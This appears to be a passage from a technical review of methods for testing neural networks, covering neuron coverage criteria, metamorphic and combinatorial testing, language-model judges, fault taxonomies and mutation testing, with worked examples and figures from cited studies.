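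Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant of the table of covariances instead, which measures the volume over which the activations spread. The determinant would be 56 for the first test set and 48 for the second. They concede that this would not solve the other problems. The determinant also takes longer to calculate, and it is always zero if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are tests.

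NLC may still help a program generate tests. Kim and colleagues think Yuan and colleagues' experiment on guiding input generation was well designed. But a developer who wants to know when to stop testing needs a score with a known maximum, which NLC lacks.

### Adversarial examples as a substitute for faults

Kim and colleagues also reject the assumption that a set of adversarial examples should have higher coverage than a set of ordinary images. Coverage measures how much of a system the tests exercise, and a test can reveal a fault while exercising very little of it.

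In the bus fare program, a single test at age twelve reveals the fault but runs only three of the four lines, so statement coverage is 75%. Tests at ages eight and forty run all four lines but don't reveal the fault. These results don't make statement coverage a bad measure of which lines have run. Similarly, a neural coverage criterion doesn't fail merely because it gives a low score to a set of adversarial examples.

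Adversarial examples are practical for researchers, who can produce thousands of them automatically and know that each one makes the network fail. But developers also have to worry about ordinary images that the network gets wrong, mislabelled training data, and mistakes in the code or settings used for training. Kim and colleagues found that studies of coverage had done little or nothing to evaluate these kinds of fault.

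They also argue that altered images may be useful even if they don't change the network's output, because they may lie closer to the boundary between two labels, where a later version of the network could fail. To check this, they made 101 mutants of a network, each with an inserted defect, and counted how many each test set could distinguish from the original. The ordinary test images detected 44 mutants, and images with harmless adversarial alterations detected 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but the result contradicts the assumption that they must be worse.

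Their objection also weakens some of the evidence against coverage. Dong and colleagues measured robustness to adversarial examples, and many of the quality measures that Yang and colleagues used also depend on adversarial examples, so both studies show that coverage is a poor guide to one kind of failure. A coverage criterion could in theory do badly on adversarial examples and still help testers find a shortcut in the training data. Li and colleagues also found no correlation, and their experiments are more relevant to such faults because they used natural inputs.

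Yuan and colleagues' ranking for variety is also open to dispute. People would probably call 10,000 noisy copies of 100 images repetitive, but the copies may produce quite different activations. Kim and colleagues compared the average activation pattern of such a set with that of the full test set. The two patterns were very close when they picked the 100 images at random, but the difference was almost 200 times as large when they took all 100 from one group of similar images.

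This shows that the result depends on which images the tester copies and how the tester defines variety. But an average pattern is a lenient measure, because a hundred typical images can match the average of 10,000 without including the unusual ones that a tester most needs. Kim and colleagues recommend building a series of test sets, each containing the one before, so that nobody can dispute which is stronger. They also recommend measuring how coverage relates to real faults, or to inserted faults where no collection of real ones is available.

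### Language models and harmless typing errors

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, studied this question in transformer language models. They used several criteria, including neuron coverage, DeepGauge's criteria and two versions of NLC, one of which updates only when the score increases. They left out path coverage, partly because its method is better suited to models that choose a label than to models that generate text. The largest model they used was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which is small and old by 2026 standards.

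The main experiment distinguished model errors from unfamiliar text, as Yuan and colleagues had tried to do for images. Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. They changed letters or words in each text to make two more sets, one where the model's answer stayed the same and one where it became wrong. In a task where the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing, misspelling "How" as "Htow" had no effect on the answer, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reversed it.

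They added each altered set to the original texts and measured the increase in coverage. The table gives the average increases for decoder-only models like Llama 2. A decoder is the part of a transformer that produces text one word or word fragment at a time.

| Criterion | Increase from harmless changes | Increase from changes that caused errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 points | 4.1 points |
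| k-multisection, 100 sections | 3.8 points | 4.2 points |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 21.6 points | 22.1 points |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 21.8 points | 22.6 points |

Error-causing changes increased boundary coverage by 22.1 points, but harmless misspellings increased it by almost as much, so the increase is not strong evidence that the criterion detects errors. Across all criteria and types of model, Ren and colleagues report an average advantage of only 0.32% for error-causing changes. Elsewhere in their results they give 0.28%, and the 33 pairs of values in their table give an average of about 0.23 percentage points, but all three figures lead to the same conclusion.

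The difference is probably real, since it was statistically significant in 16 of the 26 comparisons that could be tested, but it is too small to be useful. A tester who sees coverage rise after adding new texts learns almost nothing about whether the model got those texts wrong.

Coverage did better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared their 5,000 texts with sets of slightly altered copies of a few texts, much as Yuan and colleagues had done with images. The criteria ranked three such sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 configurations for classification, and in 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation. Most failures came from NLC or from thresholds set too low. With a threshold of 0.25, for example, neuron coverage of the BERT model was 100% for both the varied texts and the altered copies.

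They also compared 2,500 texts with one label, 5,000 texts with that same label, and 5,000 texts divided equally between two labels. Coverage increased in that order, as expected, in 30 of 33 configurations. Under most of the criteria, coverage cannot fall when a tester adds texts to an existing set, so the smallest set was likely to come last. The comparison between the two larger sets is more informative, and there the set with two labels usually had higher coverage.

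A tester with money to label only a few texts could use this to choose varied ones. But texts chosen for variety aren't a representative sample, so the tester would need to weight the accuracy measured on them.

Finally, Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide a fuzzer. The fuzzer generated 10,000 altered texts from 1,000 originals by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. If an altered text raised coverage without causing an error, the fuzzer kept it for further changes.

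| Guidance | Texts that caused errors, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

The three criteria together raised the share of error-causing texts from 15.89% to 20.45%, a gain of 4.56 percentage points. Neuron coverage alone added only 0.15 points. The paper's introduction gives the combined gain as 3.35%, but no row of the results matches that figure.

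The combined criteria found 29% more error-causing texts than random changes did, the best result for coverage in any of these experiments. At the random fuzzer's rate of success, a tester would need about 2,900 more texts to find as many errors. Using all three criteria took about 265 seconds for the classification tasks and more than two hours for the generation tasks. Ren and colleagues don't give the random fuzzer's running time, so it is unclear which approach would find more errors in the same time.

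### Code coverage is also a weak guide

Yang and colleagues point out that coverage may not be a strong indicator of good tests for conventional software either. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) made 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs and measured how well each set detected artificial faults. When they controlled for the number of tests in each set, coverage had only a low to moderate correlation with fault detection. Stricter kinds of coverage did not predict fault detection any better.

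A larger test set usually covers more code and finds more faults, so coverage and fault detection can rise together even if coverage itself adds little. Ren and colleagues dealt with the same problem by comparing harmful changes with an equal number of harmless ones. In both cases, much of the apparent value of coverage came from adding more inputs.

Opacity therefore doesn't fully explain why neuron coverage is a weak measure. Programmers can read every line of a Java program, yet its coverage score is still an unreliable measure of how many faults the tests will find. Inozemtseva and Holmes advised against using code coverage as a target for quality, but considered it useful for finding parts of a program that need more testing.

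Opacity makes this second use much harder for neural networks. From a list of neurons that no test has activated, a tester can't tell what input would activate them, or whether the network would then make a mistake.

Neuron coverage uses a network's internals without explaining them, so its poor record does not show that understanding a network would be equally unhelpful. In the *Pando* experiment, too, most tools for reading activations added little, but estimates of which facts influenced a model's answer helped somewhat. The misspellings "medicwne" and "Htow" get nearly the same credit under neuron coverage because both produced unusual activations, but only "medicwne" changed the model's answer. A tester who knew why could look for other words with the same effect.

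## How was black-box testing carried over to neural networks?

Testers can apply black-box methods to a network that nobody understands, but in ordinary software these methods depend heavily on a specification, such as the notice at the bus stop. The pedestrian detector has no such specification, so researchers had to find other ways to judge outputs and choose inputs. Each of these replaces part of the missing specification with an assumption about the task.

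### Checking one output against another

In 1998, Tsong Yueh Chen and two co-authors proposed metamorphic testing for programs whose correct output is unknown or hard to work out. The tester runs the program on an input, changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, and runs the program again. If the two outputs don't have the expected relationship, the program has failed. For example, removing a condition from a database search should never reduce the number of results.

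One metamorphic relation for the pedestrian detector uses mirror images. A street scene contains a pedestrian if and only if its mirror image does. If f is the detector and m(x) is the mirror image of x, then

f(m(x)) = f(x)

If the detector outputs "yes" for an image and "no" for its mirror image, the tester knows without a label that one of the outputs must be wrong. A computer could check all 36,000 images from an hour of driving this way. Another relation works in only one direction. Adding a second pedestrian to an image must not change the output from "yes" to "no".

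Like the formula for robustness, the mirror-image relation doesn't include the right answer, so a detector that misses a wheelchair user in both images satisfies it. The same can happen with ordinary programs. According to the notice at the bus stop, nobody pays less than a younger passenger, so

fare(age + 1) ≥ fare(age)

The faulty fare program obeys this rule at every age. It merely raises the fare one year too early.

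### Steering in fog and rain

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) applied metamorphic testing to self-driving cars with a program called DeepTest. They tested three networks that had finished second, third and sixth in a competition held by the online learning company Udacity. Each network takes images from a car's camera and outputs a steering angle. DeepTest alters the images, for example by blurring or brightening them, or by adding fog or rain with photo-editing filters. It uses neuron coverage to choose some combinations of changes, but checks the results using only inputs and outputs.

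The right steering angle should be the same whether or not it is raining. But a car can safely steer slightly more or less sharply, so a relation that required identical angles would produce many false alarms. Tian and colleagues therefore set a tolerance based on the network's usual error. Let θ̂ᵢ be the angle in the human label for image i, and θₜᵢ the network's output for the altered image. DeepTest accepts the output if

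(θ̂ᵢ − θₜᵢ)² ≤ λ × MSE

MSE is the network's average squared error on the original images, and the tester chooses λ. One network had an MSE of 0.06 on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees. With λ = 5, the largest allowed squared error is 5 × 0.06 = 0.3, so the steering may be wrong by up to √0.3 ≈ 0.55, or about 14 degrees.

This formula also needs a human label for the original image, although the tester can reuse that label for any number of altered copies. The number of failures depends strongly on λ:

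| λ | Simple changes, such as blur or brightness | Fog | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 |

With λ = 5, DeepTest reported 6,339 failures, including 820 from combinations of changes. About 65% of all the failures came from a single network in fog, so the total doesn't show how many different weaknesses the networks had. The researchers examined the reported failures and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false alarms in which the car would have steered safely. They describe this check as subjective and approximate.

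DeepTest keeps false alarms low partly by excluding changes that may alter the right steering angle, such as rotating an image by 30 degrees. It discards a simple change when that change moves the network's average error too far from its error on the original images. But this filter can hide a real weakness. If blurring made a network steer badly on nearly every image, the average error would rise and DeepTest would discard the blurred images.

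The networks controlled only steering, so these tests could not show whether a car would slow down in fog, as a careful driver would.

### Expectations about several runs

Testers can write many other expectations as relations between runs. Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, describe a general form. A k-safety property concerns k runs of a model f. It has a condition P on the inputs and a requirement Q on the inputs and outputs together:

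if P(x₁, …, xₖ), then Q(x₁, …, xₖ, f(x₁), …, f(xₖ))

"A person with no income should be refused a loan" is a 1-safety property, because one run can violate it. "A person who is refused a loan should still be refused if their income falls" is a 2-safety property, because a tester needs to compare the results of two applications that differ only in income to find a violation.

Properties of more than two runs are useful when chance affects the result. In one experiment, a network controlled a spacecraft in a simulated moon landing. Lowering the ground gives the craft more time to land, so it should succeed at least as often. But its engines behave slightly randomly, so one crash might be bad luck. Christakis and colleagues therefore ran ten games from each starting position, using the same random numbers for both, and required at least as many successes from the easier position. This is called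 a 20-safety property because it relates the results of twenty runs.

They wrote 30 properties for models that judged loan applications, hotel reviews, handwritten digits and other inputs. With 5,000 tests per property, they found violations of 24. One network read 97% of handwritten digits correctly, but it sometimes recognised a blurred digit and misread the sharp original. Of the six properties that no model violated, four concerned facts that almost never affected the models' outputs. For example, a model that ignores the size of loan instalments can't treat an applicant unfairly because of it, but its decisions may still be wrong.

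The person who writes a property decides what the model should do. One seemingly reasonable property states that a criminal's predicted risk of reoffending should not fall if the number of previous felonies rises. A violation shows only that the model departs from the writer's expectation, which may itself be wrong. This happened with the collision-avoidance networks, whose violations of one formal rule turned out to be acceptable.

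Some violations were useful for training. When Christakis and colleagues used positions where the moon-landing network had violated a property as starting points in its training, the best version had fewer violations than with ordinary training in eight of ten runs.

### Relations that physics guarantees

Some relations follow from the laws of physics, so testers don't have to guess whether they hold. In *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, Peng and Jagadeesan Nair (2026) tested networks that help grid operators decide how much each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost without breaking physical limits. Calculating this exactly is slow, so researchers train networks to approximate the answer.

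The network receives a file describing the grid, and the same grid can have many different descriptions. The researchers wrote thirteen relations for changes to the file that leave the physical problem the same. For example, a tester can

- renumber the points where power lines meet,
- describe a line from its other end,
- measure the voltage angles from a different reference point, or
- list one component as two smaller ones that add up to it.

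Let d be the original description, T the change and f the network. After the change, the tester may have to put the outputs back in their original order or add some of them together. If P stands for this step, the relation is

P(f(T(d))) = f(d)

Peng and Jagadeesan Nair checked their relations with a conventional solver before using them on neural networks. They rejected one relation for one grid because the solver's costs for the two descriptions differed by about seven parts in a billion, above their limit of one part in a billion.

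In a test of 17 models, each violated at least six of the thirteen relations. Even with a tolerance a thousand times looser, each violated at least four. Only two of the models were trained networks. The other 15 had random weights, so their results could show that a design doesn't guarantee consistent answers, but not how it would behave after training. In a separate comparison on five grids, the typical discrepancy on the worst grid exceeded the limit for twelve relations in one trained network and nine in the other.

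Reordering the rows in the file changed the cost implied by one trained network's answers by a median of 23.4%. These answers also broke physical constraints, so the figure does not estimate how much money an operator would lose. Black-box tests revealed the inconsistency, but the researchers needed the source code to trace part of it to an indexing error in the step that prepares the network's input.

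As with robustness, a network can be consistent without being right. Peng and Jagadeesan Nair also trained four models on altered descriptions. The typical discrepancy fell in all four, but every evaluated prediction still violated physical constraints. When two answers differ, the relation doesn't show which is wrong, because a grid can have more than one valid solution.

Exact relations are rare outside fields like power-grid analysis, where equations determine which descriptions of a grid are equivalent and a solver can confirm it. Nobody has equations for how much fog a tester can add to a photograph before a pedestrian can no longer be seen. Even the mirror-image relation depends on the task. It works for the pedestrian detector, but in a steering test mirroring turns a left-hand bend into a right-hand one, so the tester must reverse the expected steering angle.

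### Covering combinations of conditions

Testers also have to decide which images to use. Random pixels won't work, because they almost never form a street scene. Devanbu, Dwyer and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning & Software Engineering*, warn that methods such as fuzzing may fail here because they assume a program has well-defined behaviour for most possible inputs.

Combinatorial testing starts from a list of factors that might affect the result. Suppose the pedestrian detector's testers choose five, each with three values:

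| Factor | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | clear | rain | fog |
| Light | day | dusk | night |
| Distance | near | medium | far |
| Posture | walking | standing | seated |
| Background | road | shopfront | trees |

There are 3⁵ = 243 combinations. But many faults may depend on only one or two conditions, such as rain at night. There are ten pairs of factors, each with nine pairs of values, which makes 90 pairs to cover. Each test covers ten, so the testers need at least nine tests. Eleven are enough:

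```
00000  01112  11120  11201  12011  20111
       02221  22210  22102  21022  10222
```

The second test, 01112, shows a standing pedestrian at medium distance in front of trees, in clear weather at dusk. If the detector always fails in rain at night, it will fail at least one of the eleven tests.

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the coverage of a set of tests D as

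CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|

where Dᵗ contains the combinations of t values that appear in the tests, and Uᵗ contains all the valid ones. For pairs, t is 2. The first two tests above cover 20 of the 90 pairs, so their coverage is 22%.

The main argument for this method is that studies of ordinary software have found that interactions between a few components cause nearly all failures. Whether neural networks fail in the same way is less certain. A fault might require rain, night and a seated pedestrian together, and eleven tests could miss it because they include at most eleven of the 27 combinations of weather, light and posture. A single image is also weak evidence of how the network handles a combination.

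The list of factors partly specifies the conditions the detector should handle, but it doesn't ensure that the tests cover conditions nobody thought to include. If the testers had left out posture, they could have covered every pair without an image of a wheelchair user.

### Letting a network group the images

Cody and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence on human ideas by adding a factor that a network had learned. They used an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a few numbers and then approximately reconstructs the image from them. They reduced each image's compressed form to two numbers, treated these as coordinates on a map, and divided the map into 25 squares. Images in the same square have similar compressed forms, although nobody has named what they share.

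The experiment used a classifier trained on upright handwritten digits. Besides orientation, the factors were which digit the image showed, whether that digit normally has a closed loop, and how much ink the image contained. The researchers rotated the images and checked whether every pair of factor values in the rotated images also occurred in the upright ones.

| Rotation | Accuracy if every pair had occurred | Accuracy if at least one pair was new | Images with a new pair, out of 10,000 |
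|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96% | 81% | 161 |
| 30° | 76% | 51% | 375 |
| 45° | 49% | 18% | 1,683 |
| 90° | 21% | 9% | 3,152 |

The classifier was much less accurate on images with a new pair, so a tester could use this method to find difficult images without access to the classifier's internals. Without the learned factor, coverage had no correlation with error.

But most failures occurred in images without a new pair. At 30 degrees, the accuracies imply about 2,300 failures among these images and about 180 among those with a new pair, so a tester who examined only the images with a new pair would have missed 93% of the failures. The method also needed the correct label for each test image, because one factor was the digit itself and another depended on it.

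Cody and colleagues argue that their results refute the earlier finding by Li and his co-authors that coverage does not correlate with errors on natural inputs. But their experiment measured coverage of combinations of input features instead of neurons, and it rotated the images artificially, so the two results are not directly comparable.

### Searching for a crash in a simulator

Search-based testing uses the results of earlier tests to decide which ones to run next, whereas combinatorial testers can choose all their tests in advance. The search-based approach works well in driving simulators, where a program can change the speed of a car or the position of a pedestrian and run the scene again.

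The search needs a score for how close each test came to failure, such as the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian. Suppose the car passes 6 metres from the pedestrian in one scene and 2 metres in another. Neither test fails, but the search keeps the second scene and changes it slightly, perhaps by making the pedestrian step out half a second later. If the distance falls to 0.8 metres, the search continues from the changed scene. It can gradually approach a collision that random scenes would rarely produce.

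Tian and colleagues describe a 2016 system by Abdessalem and other researchers for testing software that warns drivers about pedestrians they might not see. The system searched for failures without needing access to the software's internals. The search had several goals at once, and experts decided which situations were critical.

The simulator places every pedestrian itself, so their positions are available without anyone labelling the images. The tester still has to specify what counts as a failure. If the only rule is not to hit anyone, a car that never moves will pass every test in which nobody runs into it. The same rule would also count unavoidable collisions as failures, for example when a pedestrian steps out one metre in front of a fast car.

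The moon-landing experiment suggests a way to deal with unavoidable crashes. Christakis and colleagues took their starting positions from a fuzzer that had run for two hours. Because some positions might have been hopeless, they compared each one with an easier or harder position instead of counting every crash as a failure. Similarly, if a car can stop for a pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead, it should also stop for one who steps out 30 metres ahead in otherwise identical conditions. If it doesn't, the tester can't excuse the collision as unavoidable.

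As with other generated inputs, a simulated failure may not occur on a real road, and the number of collisions a search finds is not an estimate of how often the car would crash.

### Asking the same question in other words

People can ask a language model about almost anything, so no short list of factors covers its inputs. Metamorphic testing is easier to apply. If two questions mean the same thing, their answers should agree. A model that answers "yes" to "Is it safe to eat raw kidney beans?" and "no" to "Can people safely eat kidney beans without cooking them?" has given at least one wrong answer.

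Small changes in a prompt's wording have sometimes had large effects on test results. Peng and Jagadeesan Nair cite a 2024 study in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, moved models' measured accuracy by tens of percentage points. Another study from the same year found that a ranking of models based on one prompt might not hold for other prompts. Both studies used models that are now old.

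A more recent experiment found smaller effects on accuracy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave ten models short or detailed instructions for judging whether answers were correct, and the choice rarely affected accuracy. This isn't a true paraphrase test, because the detailed instructions added guidance and examples, and the task was fairly clear.

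A paraphrase test works only if both questions have the same meaning. "Can I record this phone call?" might be about the law or about the phone. A model may also give different answers to the same prompt, so testers need to repeat each question before attributing a difference to the wording. If both answers are several paragraphs long, testers also have to decide whether they agree, and they often use another language model to do this.

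### A language model as judge

A model judge can assess thousands of answers that would take people weeks to read. But the judge can also be wrong, and its accuracy depends on the task and the information it receives.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested judges on 600 answers to difficult exam questions. The judges also received the correct answer to each question, so they only had to decide whether the two matched. They were right 96.5% of the time on average.

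This figure is partly circular. The researchers tried 60 judges, each a different combination of model, instructions and reasoning effort. If at least 90% of the judges agreed on an answer, the researchers counted it as correct. They decided only the remaining 47 cases by hand. The judges were therefore right by definition in the 429 cases where they all agreed. The overall average implies that they were right in only about 55% to 82% of the 47 doubtful cases.

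Judges with similar accuracy also made different kinds of mistakes. The share of errors in which the judge accepted a wrong answer changed by up to 56.1 percentage points when one model replaced another. A judge with 96.5% accuracy makes 21 mistakes on 600 answers. If all 21 are wrong answers it accepted, the tested model's score is 3.5 percentage points too high, and if all 21 are correct answers it rejected, the score is 3.5 points too low.

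Judges often don't receive the correct answer. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, studied judges that looked for errors in text based on source documents. In one case, a user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system replied that its sources didn't contain the answer. A judge that received only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also received the sources, it noticed that one of them gave a price range.

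Kumar and colleagues compared three judges with and without the source. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty texts that a judge flags and the share of correct texts that it accepts. Random guessing would score 50%. The judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source, and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. The most expensive judges cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but this made much less difference than access to the source. The researchers work for a company, Hosho, and most of the numerical predictions they had recorded beforehand failed, but the gain from seeing the source was consistent across all three judges.

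*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) reports similar results for small, openly available models that judged answers to factual questions. Retrieving relevant documents raised one judge's accuracy on a set of questions from 44% to 88%.

A poorly informed judge can also do harm if a system acts on its comments. In one of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a model's answers met 84% of their instructions. After the model revised them using comments from a judge that had not received the instructions, they met only 70%. When the researchers simply told the model to revise its answers, they met 87%.

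### Why several judges may not help

Testers often use several judges and accept the majority verdict. This works best if the judges make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges were wrong about the same cases. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide roughly as much independent evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

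judges. For ten judges based on small open models, ρ was 0.206, so together they were worth about 3.5 independent judges.

The problem was worse for stronger models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. On the first dataset, their average accuracy was 92% and a majority vote reached 93.3%. On a second dataset about safety, their average accuracy was 71%, but the majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

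The researchers did not establish why these models share so many errors. As in differential testing, models may give the same answer only because they share a weakness, so testers need some cases with trusted labels.

### On whose authority does a judge decide?

Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, argue that the phrase "LLM as a judge" describes how testers get a verdict but not why they should trust it. Their example is a program that reports whether 1900 was a leap year. A judge may reject the answer "yes" because a written rule excludes most years divisible by 100, or because of something it learned in training. If somebody disputes the verdict, the tester can point to a rule only in the first case.

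The same distinction applies to judges of neural networks. A judge given the correct exam answer relies on whoever wrote it, and one given a source document relies on that document. A judge given neither relies only on its training, and the tester can't easily check whether what it learned is true.

Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which language models wrote or acted as oracles, mostly for ordinary software. In 42 of them, the oracle used no specification. In 17, it relied mainly on the model's own knowledge. Mughal and Bilal didn't measure whether such verdicts are less accurate, but the experiments with missing sources suggest that they often are.

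Testers can also compare a judge with human experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 13 studies that reported how often judges agreed with medical experts, with a range of 66% to 96% and a median of 83%. Agreement was weaker in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), where models compared answers to doctors' questions. The correlation with specialists' ratings was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8. Combining several models gave −0.067, or almost no correlation.

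An automated judge can agree with human raters on most answers and still differ from them systematically. In a test of legal answers described in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), the judge and the human raters agreed on 88.3% of cases. In almost all the other cases, the raters accepted an answer that the judge rejected, often because it lacked detail. The tested model's accuracy was therefore 72.0% according to the raters but 62.1% according to the judge.

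Some tasks have no single standard for measuring a judge. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of research reports written by AI systems. Two experts agreed 58% of the time, while the judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time. The experiment used only ten pairs, so the difference is uncertain.

The judge may then settle a question that the specification leaves open. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared how three human examiners and 26 language models marked answers from a Thai bar exam. The examiners and models agreed where the rules prescribed the marks. When the rules didn't prescribe a mark, the examiners split between two reasonable interpretations, but nearly all the models followed the majority's. A tester who chose the judge that agreed most often with the examiners would adopt the majority interpretation,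 although the exam's rules don't require it.

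## What counts as a fault, and which methods find more of them?

White-box and black-box methods both give developers a list of wrong outputs, but the method that finds more of them doesn't always reveal more things to repair. Suppose one method finds 100 images on which the pedestrian detector fails, all showing wheelchair users. The developers could probably repair all 100 failures by collecting more images of wheelchair users. Another method finds only 40 failures but reveals more things to repair, because its images show wheelchair users, people behind umbrellas and children at dusk.

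With ordinary software, a tester can avoid this problem by counting faults instead of failures. One wrong character in the bus fare program overcharges every twelve-year-old, but it is still one fault. A network has no faulty line of code to find, so researchers have to decide what to count.

### Grouping similar failures

A count of wrong outputs is easy to inflate. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* that a tester who has found one misclassified image can make many more by altering it very slightly. They examined 30 prominent papers on testing neural networks and judged that 16 used unsuitable measures of success, such as the number of wrong outputs.

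*DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) instead counts each group of similar failures as one fault. It passes every misclassified image through VGG-16, a network trained on a large collection of photographs, which turns the image into a list of numbers describing its visual features. It adds the correct label and the tested network's wrong one to the list, and a clustering program then groups images with similar values.

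One of their networks classified 87.85% of 10,000 handwritten digits correctly, which leaves 1,215 failures. The clustering found 85 faults, or about one for every 14 failures.

The researchers say their earlier experiments support this method, because images in the same group typically failed for the same reason. But a group is a set of failures, not the defect that caused them. Li and colleagues created one defect when they swapped the labels of the eights and zeros in their training data, but the clustering would probably report at least two faults, because an eight read as a zero and a zero read as an eight have different labels. Two defects that affect similar images could also end up in one group.

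### Mistakes that developers report

Other researchers start from developers' mistakes. For *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019), Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues read 1,059 discussions and code changes from GitHub and Stack Overflow and found 149 that concerned faults specific to neural networks. They also interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners, and sorted the resulting 375 examples into 92 types. One developer had loaded data with its dimensions in the wrong order, and the program ran without reporting an error.

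The interviews and the online material gave very different results. A shortage of training data came up 14 times in the interviews and never online. Wrong tensor shapes, meaning arrays of numbers with the wrong dimensions, came up 21 times online and only five times in the interviews. This may be because people on a website can help correct code but can't supply missing images.

Another 21 developers then said which kinds of fault they had met, and rated those kinds. The table gives some of their answers.

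| Kind of fault | Had met it | Rated it critical | Needed high effort to find and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, such as too few images or wrong labels | 95% | 61% | 78% |
| Training settings, such as the learning rate | 86% | 11% | 44% |
| Preparation of the training data | 86% | 28% | 33% |
| Wrong tensor shape | 67% | 21% | 0% |
| Missing, redundant or wrong layer | 24% | 0% | 0% |

The survey is small, but its results fit the view that data causes much of the difficulty.

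A developer can correct any fault in this taxonomy, which isn't always true of a cluster. To compare testing methods this way, however, researchers need programs known to contain such faults. Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, checked five collections of these programs and found 305 of the 490 faults suitable for analysis. They asked whether the faulty code, the correction and the training data each matched the original report, and whether the data were realistic. Only 47 of these faults, about 15%, met all four conditions.

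In one original report, a network recognised 10% of handwritten digits, apparently because its developer had rescaled the wrong data. Correcting this raised accuracy to 95%. The version in the collection also changed the batch size and the functions in two layers, so it no longer isolates the developer's mistake. In another report, a network could never predict a negative number. The collection's makers trained this network on the correct answers printed in the post as an illustration, arranged in eight columns, instead of on the developer's data.

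Jahangirova and colleagues then dropped the conditions about data for faults that concern only tensor shapes. They tried to reproduce 90 faults and succeeded with 49. A method's score on these collections is therefore weak evidence of how well it would find faults in practice.

### Inserting faults on purpose

Testers who lack real faults can insert artificial ones. In mutation testing, they make many copies of a program, each with one small change, and check whether their tests can distinguish each copy from the original. Suppose the bus company has corrected the second line of its program to "if age <= 12". This corrected program is the original, and it charges 0 at age 8 and 5 at age 40.

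| Change | Fare at 8 | Fare at 40 | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fare = 5" becomes "fare = 6" | 0 | 6 | yes |
| "fare = 0" becomes "fare = 1" | 1 | 5 | yes |
| "<=" becomes ">=" | 5 | 0 | yes |
| "<=" becomes "<" | 0 | 5 | no |

The two tests detect three of the four mutants, so their mutation score is 75%. The remaining mutant contains the original fault, which the two tests missed despite covering every branch. A test at age twelve detects it. No test could detect the change to "if age < 13", because that mutant charges the right fare for every age in whole years. Testers try to leave such equivalent mutants out of the score.

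Mutation testing rests on two assumptions, which *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (Panichella and Liem, 2021) traces to the early literature. One is that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, so small changes resemble their mistakes. The other is that tests that detect all the simple faults will also detect most of the complicated ones. Several studies of ordinary software have found that mutants are valid substitutes for real faults.

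*DeepMutation* (2018) was one of the first attempts to do this for neural networks. It makes mutants by changing

- the training data, for example by giving some images wrong labels,
- the structure of the network before training, for example by removing a layer, or
- the finished network, for example by adding random noise to its weights.

Changing the weights of a trained network is quick, but for the other two kinds of mutation, the tester has to train a new network for every mutant.

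The ordinary mutation score does not work well here. A set of 10,000 test images will almost certainly include one on which a mutant and the original network disagree, so nearly any large test set would score close to 100%. *DeepMutation* therefore counts classes, the categories a network chooses between. The tests detect a class in a mutant if they include an image that the original correctly assigns to that class and the mutant does not. With M mutants and C classes,

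score = (number of classes detected, added up over all mutants) / (M × C)

Suppose a tester has two mutants of a network that classifies the ten digits. If the tests detect six classes in one mutant and three in the other, the score is 9/20, or 45%.

Because training is partly random, two networks with the same design and training data will disagree on some images even if nobody has inserted a fault. So if a tester inserts a fault by mislabelling some training images, and the new network then misreads a seven, the wrong labels may not be the cause.

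Researchers have since proposed criteria that take this randomness into account, as *DeepMetis* (2021) notes. The usual approach is to train both the original design and the mutant many times and compare the two groups. Suppose 20 original networks have an average accuracy of 98.0% on the test set and 20 mutants average 97.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points in each group. The difference is

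(98.0 − 97.0) / 0.5 = 2 standard deviations

which chance is very unlikely to explain. If the mutants averaged 97.9%, the difference would be only 0.2 standard deviations, and the tester could not conclude that the test set had detected anything. This verdict applies to the whole test set, so it doesn't identify the images that revealed the fault.

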